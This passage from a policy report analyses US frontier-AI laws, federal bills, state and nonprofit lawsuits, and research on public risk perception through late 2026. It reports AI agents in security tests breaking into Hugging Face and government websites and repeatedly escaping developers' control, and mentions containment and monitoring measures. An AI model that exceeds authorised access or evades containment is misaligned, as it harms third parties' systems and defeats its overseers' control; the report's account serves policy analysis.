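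Dougherty also writes that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. But Levi and colleagues say that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also describes it as the first. The lawyers are probably right, because they compared the statutes for clients who have to comply with them.

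The penalties are modest. A company that skips its first audit can be fined up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just over the threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each. By comparison, a negligent breach of California's Adam's Law that affected 10,000 children could cost a chatbot company $50 million.

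### Why OpenAI changed sides

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. In April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Engine says the company described this as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the rest of the country.

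The Illinois bill also required much less than SB 1047 would have. By then OpenAI had to comply with SB 53, so a third law with nearly the same reporting duties would add little work apart from the audit. Three matching laws are also easier for a company to comply with than fifty different ones. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states have about 40 percent of the American AI market, which would make it impractical to build a separate product for the rest of the country.

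Engine, which represents startups, warns that rules designed for the richest developers will also affect the small companies that build on their models. The laws' main duties apply only to the developers, but small companies may be affected if developers pass on their costs or restrict access to their models.

### Connecticut's whistleblowers and California's auditors

Connecticut had tried twice to pass a broad AI law before it enacted SB 5 in 2026. The law protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, sets rules for chatbots and young people's safety, and creates a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can test AI products under lighter rules. The frontier provision is a small part of the law and places almost no burden on developers beyond prohibiting them from punishing employees who speak up.

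On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a California system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The laws partly address TechNet's complaint in Illinois that no recognised certification existed, but neither seems to require frontier developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. Illinois will require audits but won't have a register of auditors.

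Virginia is further behind. Under HB 797, a state commission will study whether independent organisations could assess AI systems against best practice.

### What survived, and what is still missing

The laws of all three states require published safety frameworks and incident reports. Whistleblower protection was in SB 1047 and is now law in California, Illinois and Connecticut. Audit requirements took longer to pass: an early version of SB 1047 included them, but SB 53 did not. Illinois adopted them two years later, with support from two of the companies that will have to pay for the audits.

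No American legislature has required a licence to train a frontier model, limited the computing power a developer may use, or given officials a general power to halt a model's development. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further by letting the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses serious risks. This power applies to what companies offer in Europe, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from training a more capable model.

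A present-harm law does give American courts a power of this kind. Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a felony to train an AI to provide emotional support, and it lets courts order an offending model to be shut down or retrained. By contrast, no state frontier law lets officials shut down a model because it might help to cause a mass killing. Tennessee's legislators were presumably thinking of companion apps rather than frontier developers, and nobody seems to have tested the provision. Still, it suggests that legislators don't object to shutdown powers in themselves. They may care more about the likely cost to large companies and how concrete the harm is.

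The votes don't suggest much hostility among legislators to regulating frontier risk. Only one California senator voted against SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill after most of the large AI companies had opposed it.

### The summer of 2026

If legislators need to see concrete harm before they act, they got an example in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An August investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

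By early September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests. Google reported incidents too, and OpenAI's models turned out to have broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly, writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

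Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access to its systems from inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he would match this. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but didn't promise anything similar. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

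These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. The table lists the main legal and political steps of that half-year and shows which had begun before the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date, 2026 | Step | Status | Under way before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois SB 315 signed | Law | Yes, passed in May |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Bill | Yes, from a June draft |
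| 9 September | California SB 813 and AB 1405 signed | Law | Yes, introduced in 2025 |
| 16 September | Senate "kill switch" bill blocked | Bill | Apparently not |
| 29 September | Senator Warner's safety bill blocked | Bill | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | No |
| October | Federal task force on AI; ten recommended practices for AI developers | No binding duties | No |
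| October | Anthropic's draft bill circulated in Congress | Draft | Apparently not |

The incidents could have helped the two California bills pass, because the legislature was still in session in August, but they can't explain why anyone wrote the bills.

### Two blocked bills and an accord

Members of Congress reacted quickly. On 15 September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to have the federal government assess and monitor AI systems (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House urged their leaders to act on the "warning shots" (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, as *A Narrow Path* proposes. Stanciuc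 (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators didn't expect any of these measures to advance.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried anyway with a bill that would have made AI companies build in a way to switch off a rogue system. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it at once, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people in it. Kennedy admitted there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulation (WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)). Paul's point about procedure was fair, but it was a reason to hold hearings, and Congress had already had three years to do so.

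On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

These defeats are weak evidence of how many senators want rules for frontier AI, because a single objection can block a request for unanimous consent. Bills about present harms can be blocked the same way. A day after blocking Warner, Cruz blocked a bill by Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over deepfakes, as reported in Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

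On the day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI joined President Trump in signing an accord on frontier safety, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump opposes regulation, and two weeks earlier he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review what the auditors find. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine. But audits had been the most disputed part of the Illinois bill in May, and by the end of September all six companies had agreed to them. It will be harder for those companies to argue in future that audits are unworkable.

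In October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. Three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for testing AI agents, such as limiting the agents' network access and preventing them from accessing monitoring systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

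### Three federal drafts

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill most like the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, and would replace the patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the sponsors took the bill from their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act.

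The incidents did affect this bill. By late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the three state laws seems to have been written with containment in mind. But House leaders held no vote on the bill. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, and by 17 September none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week election recess.

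In the Senate, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, discussed a more ambitious bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, although companies could challenge that in court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests.

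That draft combined most of the features that have stopped other AI bills. It had a duty of care, like the Kids Online Safety Act and Colorado's first AI law, and a power over releases that no state has adopted. It also included preemption, which had already failed in Congress several times. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

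Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model made a disaster foreseeable and imminent. According to Lau and colleagues, the disaster would have to involve a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, and it would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier.

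Safety advocates called Anthropic's proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Calvin, by then at the campaign group Encode AI, said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. The criticism of the thresholds seems right, because an evaluator could rarely show in advance that a disaster on that scale was both foreseeable and imminent. Courts might therefore rarely be able to use the power to block a model. Even so, Anthropic, a leading developer, had proposed letting courts block its own products, which goes beyond anything in the three state laws it had supported.

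### Is frontier risk now a present harm?

Legislators now talk about the danger from AI differently than they did in 2024, when an opponent of SB 1047 dismissed it as theoretical. In July 2026 Didech said the harms covered by the Illinois bill were not theoretical, and cited a mass shooting inspired by AI and the use of AI to attack a town's water and drainage utility. By September Hawley and Blumenthal were writing that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do.

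The incidents still lack much of what made present-harm laws easy to pass. The victims were mostly companies and government agencies, which don't testify the way Elliston Berry or Maria Raine did. The damage was also small, and none of the disclosed break-ins appears to have come anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion, the Illinois law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Trahan and her colleagues asked Congress to respond "before true catastrophes occur", so even the legislators most alarmed by the incidents treated them mainly as evidence that something worse could happen.

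Legislators can now point to AI agents that did things nobody had authorised. These incidents have been enough to revive old frontier-risk bills and attract Republican sponsors, but not to get a binding law past congressional leaders or the president.

It is also too early to conclude that the focusing events failed. The worst disclosures came after most state legislatures had adjourned for the year and when Congress was about to leave for an election. Congress didn't pass the Oil Pollution Act until the year after the Exxon Valdez spill. The quick steps taken in 2026 either needed no new statute or finished a bill already written. The legislative sessions that open in January 2027 will be the first real test of whether the events lead to new laws.

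### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, though he can still object to unanimous consent. The FRONTIER Act will probably expire when the current Congress ends, but its sponsors could reintroduce it under friendlier leaders.

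A Senate bill would still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. Only three House Republicans signed the September letter. A bill the president would sign is therefore much more likely to become law than one he would veto, which favours something close to the accord he has already accepted.

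Democrats also haven't decided how to handle the subject. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea because it would take work away from their committees.

Change may come sooner in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. All three states with full frontier laws passed them under Democratic control, so a legislator who wants to copy SB 315 now has more states where it might pass. It isn't clear how much a fourth or fifth copy would add, because the same few companies already have to comply with the first three. A new state law would make more difference if it required something those three don't, such as an outside judgement on whether a model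 is safe enough to release.

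## Can child-safety and consumer law carry frontier-risk measures?

Child-safety law can carry some frontier-risk measures, such as audits, but it barely addresses how companies train and test their most capable models. Consumer law might reach further. In the second half of 2026, state attorneys general and nonprofits used it to ask courts for orders stronger than anything in a state frontier law, including a halt to new models. No court seems to have granted such an order so far.

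### Similar duties for different dangers

California's SB 1119, Adam's Law, protects children who use companion chatbots. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are meant to prevent mass casualties and loss of control.

| Duty | SB 1119 (child safety) | SB 53 (frontier risk) | SB 315 (frontier risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release, for harm to children | As the developer's own safety plan provides | As the developer's own safety plan provides |
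| Published safety plan | Crisis protocol only | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| Independent audit | Every two years, from January 2029 at the latest | No | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Incident reporting | To a parent, if a child seriously self-harms | To the state, within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes |
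| Private suits | By children, for actual harm | No | No |
| Power to stop a product | No, but a riskier version needs an audit before release | No | No |

SB 1119 and SB 315 are most alike on audits, but their auditors would look for different things even in the same model. An SB 1119 auditor might check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal 15-year-old to a crisis service, while an SB 315 auditor might check whether the developer ran the bioweapons tests it promised in its safety plan. SB 1119 also covers injury to a single child, whereas SB 315 covers only catastrophes.

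The child-safety law is stricter than SB 53 and SB 315 in one way. It specifies what companies must try to prevent, whereas the other two leave the contents of the safety plan to each developer. Legislators could list bad chatbot behaviour because parents and researchers had described it in detail. There is no agreed list of test results that should stop the release of a frontier model.

The audit before release is probably the clause most worth copying. SB 1119 requires one whenever a new version increases the risk to children, while neither frontier law requires a developer to wait for an outsider's judgement. Incident reporting would be much harder to adapt, because a notice to a parent may help one family but doesn't alert officials to a model that has escaped its test environment.

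Until 2032, SB 1119's audits have the same revenue threshold as the frontier laws, so many of the same companies would face both kinds of audit. Adding frontier questions to a child-safety audit would therefore place few new companies under audit but would give California a check that SB 53 lacks.

### Combined bills and liability bills

A legislative vehicle is a bill with its own support that can also carry provisions with a different aim. In 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 carried whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees alongside its chatbot rules. But that protection costs developers little, so the law is weak evidence that a child-safety bill could carry an expensive measure.

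In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did the opposite, taking the FRONTIER Act out of their broader draft and introducing it separately. State constitutions can also limit what a bill combines. California's and Illinois's both confine a bill to one subject. A bill on AI safety could probably cover both children and catastrophic risk, but a bill on children's use of the internet might not.

Product liability avoids the problem of combining subjects, because it lets people sue over a defective product whatever injury it caused. U.S. legislators have made little progress with it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which could have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers.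 The Senate's draft duty to design AI products against catastrophic risks stalled in September 2026. Courts have moved sooner, as the product-defect ruling in the Setzer case showed.

The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so the family of a child injured by a chatbot could use it, but not a company like Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into.

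Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost $2 trillion and the developer could pay at most $200 billion, the threat of a lawsuit would deter the developer no more than if the disaster cost $200 billion. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a disaster killed everyone, as in the worst predictions, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

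### Four attempts to use consumer law

Consumer protection laws prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices and have no exemption for AI, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out. Several of the suits also rely on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets courts stop conduct that endangers public health or safety.

| Who acted | Legal theory | Remedy sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
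| California's attorney general | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Safer practices, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Filed 16 November 2026 |
| Florida's attorney general | Deceptive practices; product liability; public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards; no ChatGPT for minors | Requested 28 September; pending in mid-November |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | None yet | Investigating; subpoenas issued in October |
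| Four nonprofits | Unfair competition; public nuisance | A halt to developing the most advanced models | Filed 12 November 2026 |

### California sues over the Hugging Face break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, after removing the safeguards it builds into released products. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. The company also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

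Bonta alleges that OpenAI engaged in deception by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. He also argues that the tests are a nuisance because they endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

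The suit is a useful test case because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was not selling. A nuisance claim doesn't require a sale, so it could cover model testing that a rule on products would miss. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a claim under it can rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 may have been less attractive because it mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans.

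The main weakness is that the remedy doesn't fit the deception claim well. A company can stop deceiving customers by promising less, without making its tests any safer. The nuisance claim would better support an order to change the tests themselves, but for that Bonta has to persuade a court that a break-in at one company, and similar incidents elsewhere, amount to a danger to the general public. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. That point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than the industry's, but it is not a full defence.

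### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 in a case about children, violence and misleading safety claims. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the suit has ten counts, including strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

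In September Florida added frontier risk to its case against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a single request for a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. In the motion, the state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica report. The state also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees and a warning about catastrophic loss of control from Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board.

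The judge has no standard to apply to Florida's request and would have to decide which safeguards are enough and who is qualified to approve them. Illinois legislators spent months on those questions for a much milder law. What ChatGPT said to teenagers may justify keeping them off it, but it proves little about the next model OpenAI trains. For that model, Florida relies mostly on future harm, and it writes in its motion that no agent has "yet" shut down a power grid.

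OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models days before Florida filed, which made an emergency order look less necessary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the pause ended on 1 October, so it is now a weaker argument against an order.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October made a similar attempt. They want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), only some of the demands seek this. Since nobody can yet reliably prove that a model is aligned, such an order would be close to a ban, and much closer to Plan A than any American statute is.

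Most of the legal argument in the lawsuits against OpenAI concerns issues other than frontier risk. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that their primary claim is that OpenAI called harmful products safe. Iowa's complaint has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. Courts usually fit a remedy to the violation they find, so a state that won only on harm to children would have a weak case for an order about self-improving AI.

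These suits could still produce results through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims from nearly every state, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But 42 attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, about three years earlier. If the OpenAI suits take as long, they will end in 2029, by which time Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to do all of AI research.

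### The FTC asks for documents

In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the recent security incidents and on their safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Lau and colleagues report that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, so there is no remedy to assess yet.

The FTC has often settled privacy cases with orders that require outside assessments for many years, as it did with Facebook in 2012. A similar settlement could plausibly require a frontier developer to undergo audits under a binding federal order, without a vote in Congress, though it would cover only the company that signed.

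The FTC's position looks weakest on deception, because a deception case depends on what the company told people. Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The FTC would find it hard to argue that a company that says this has hidden the danger, though the company could still have misdescribed particular safeguards.

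A further difficulty is that a future settlement may reflect a company's relations with the White House as much as the risk from its models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of President Trump's AI task force, and the administration prefers voluntary measures. Anthropic, which is in court with the Pentagon over a separate matter, has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

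### Nonprofits ask for a halt

In the broadest suit, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, are asking a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful: letting AI improve itself, developing superintelligence or AI with human-level general ability, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other computers, or that can escape control. If the groups won, a judge would impose something like the ban in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*.

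The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such statements show that the companies knew of a danger but don't establish how likely it is, and the companies can reply that the predictions were about what the whole industry might cause.

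The nonprofits must also show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice cost them money or property. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits can argue that they did so, but the companies will probably contest it. Bonta, as a public prosecutor, does not have to show such a loss.

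Even if the groups are allowed to sue, halting development would be a very large remedy under a general law on business practices. The companies can point out that California's legislature considered frontier AI twice, passed SB 53, and chose to regulate development instead of stopping it. A judge might well conclude that legislators should decide whether to order a halt. The groups' strongest answer is that the legislature acted before the break-ins of 2026, and that courts can stop a nuisance that no statute mentions.

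### Honest companies may pay for their honesty

Companies are being sued for contradictory reasons. California accuses OpenAI of making its testing sound too safe, while the nonprofits use Anthropic's own warnings against it. A cautious lawyer might advise both companies to say as little as possible about risk and to keep no more records of near misses than the law requires. That would be a loss, because outsiders learned of many of the 2026 incidents from the companies' own disclosures.

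Laws like SB 53 have an advantage here because if every large developer has to report incidents, none gains by keeping quiet. But SB 53 only requires developers to report serious incidents, so it may not cover most of the 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged.

In September, four subscribers filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, Lau and colleagues report. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore being sued both for not stopping and for agreeing to slow down. General consumer law can't settle this conflict, but a frontier statute could by specifying what safety cooperation is allowed.

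### What rules about products and customers miss

Suppose a company trains a new model and uses it only for its own AI research. SB 1119 doesn't apply, because no child can open the model. Deception law applies only if the company has made misleading claims about it. SB 53 fits this case better, because it covers models based on the computing power used to train them, whether or not anyone buys them. For transition plans, internal use is perhaps the most important gap in child-safety and consumer law, since Kokotajlo's worst scenarios begin with AI that speeds up research inside a company.

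The EU has a similar problem. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, but legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny. They probably disagree because the Act's duties largely concern AI that companies offer or use in the EU, and some of the agents were being tested in the United States.

Theft of a model's weights is another gap. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The security rules in consumer law mainly protect customers' personal data. A thief could take the weights of a dangerous model without touching any customer's records, and a child-safety auditor would have no reason to check whether that was possible.

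Training decisions are hard to regulate under these laws for a different reason. When a company decides to use more of its computing power for research, or to let a model help design its successor, no customer has lost anything yet. Florida and the eight states are trying to control such decisions through court orders. A judge can issue such an order, but would then have to supervise technical choices that change weekly, probably with help from a court-appointed expert.

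State courts also have little power over projects abroad. They can bind a foreign company that sells to their residents, but not a laboratory that the Chinese government runs for its own use. If the nonprofits won completely, five American companies would have to stop, but every foreign developer could continue. The plans by MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose an international agreement largely for this reason.

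### Would the auditors and regulators carry over?

Supporters of using child-safety law to carry frontier-risk measures can argue that the institutions it creates matter more than the particular danger it addresses. Once California has independent auditors, conflict-of-interest rules and officials who know the AI companies, it could add frontier duties at little extra cost. SB 813 and AB 1405 are steps toward this, because their systems for evaluators and auditors aren't limited to child safety.

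Checking a chatbot's child-safety measures and testing a model for dangerous abilities require different skills and resources. To check a chatbot's crisis protocol, an auditor can pose as a troubled teenager in many conversations, inspect the default settings and read the company's records. To test a model for dangerous abilities, an evaluator may need biologists or professional hackers, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and a test environment more secure than the one OpenAI's agents escaped. An accounting firm could learn to audit crisis protocols fairly quickly, but it would have to hire different people to test for dangerous abilities.

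Testing for frontier risks can also require far more trials than testing for child safety. If an auditor runs 3,000 realistic test conversations and sees no failures, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. That would be a useful limit on how often a model fails to make a crisis referral. Showing with the same confidence that a model helps with a bioweapon less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way when it was not being tested.

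How much of child-safety auditing carries over to frontier audits depends on what the frontier audit is for. Checking whether a developer follows its own plan, as SB 315 requires, mostly involves reviewing records and conducting interviews. Child-safety auditors could learn to do much of that, but they would be far less prepared to judge whether a model is safe to release.

The timetable also weakens the argument that child-safety audits will prepare auditors for frontier work. Illinois's frontier audits begin in January 2028, up to a year before the deadline for California's first chatbot audits. The early frontier auditors may therefore be the ones who teach child-safety auditors how to get access to an AI company's systems.

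Experienced regulators would probably be more useful than experienced auditors, but they need the right powers. Bonta's office has long handled consumer cases, but it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A frontier law could give such an office a right to detailed incident records and the staff to understand them.

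## Does attention to present harms help or hinder action on catastrophic risk?

Attention to present harms doesn't seem to make people or state legislatures less willing to act on catastrophic risk, but it has sometimes hindered action in Congress. Child-safety bills delayed a frontier-risk bill by several weeks in the summer of 2026, and the White House considered backing child-safety bills in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. But child-safety groups have done much to protect those state laws.

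Debates tend to mix three claims: that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another, that work on one takes legislators' time away from the other, and that campaigns on present harms win allies who can help later with catastrophic risk. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters could worry about both deepfakes and extinction while a Senate committee has time for only one bill.

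### Do people stop worrying about one danger when they read about another?

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, using samples balanced for gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

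Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

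The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

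Both changes in the first row and the 0.18 change in the second remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance. In the larger third study, the same measure rose slightly. The simple average of these two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect on this measure is still possible.

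People in every group, including those who had read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

These results don't directly show whether stories about deepfakes and chatbots make people worry less about catastrophe, which is the question that matters for frontier-risk laws. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate risks, but the text of their article gives no estimate of how those headlines affected concern about existential risk. They have published their data, so other researchers could estimate this effect. It doesn't seem to have been the main question of any published experiment.

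In the first study, people who read about extinction also came to see AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm (a rise of 0.18), which suggests that worry about one danger from AI spreads to others. If it spreads in both directions, a story about a deepfake would slightly increase concern about catastrophe. This is only a guess, because people started out more worried about immediate harms, and the effect was weaker in the third study. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news about chatbots and teenagers.

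*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals. But it points out that the results do not show how attention to one risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

### Committee time in the summer of 2026

The clearest case of a present-harm bill delaying a frontier-risk bill occurred in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, told parents at a rally in May that Congress had to protect children even "if we do nothing else in Washington" (The Washington Times, 2026). By 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

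Cruz had planned a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. Stan reports that he cancelled it to focus on child safety. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee took up child-safety bills instead and put off broader AI regulation until after the recess (Legis1). It approved four bills by voice vote, including the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on children's chatbots and one on AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*).

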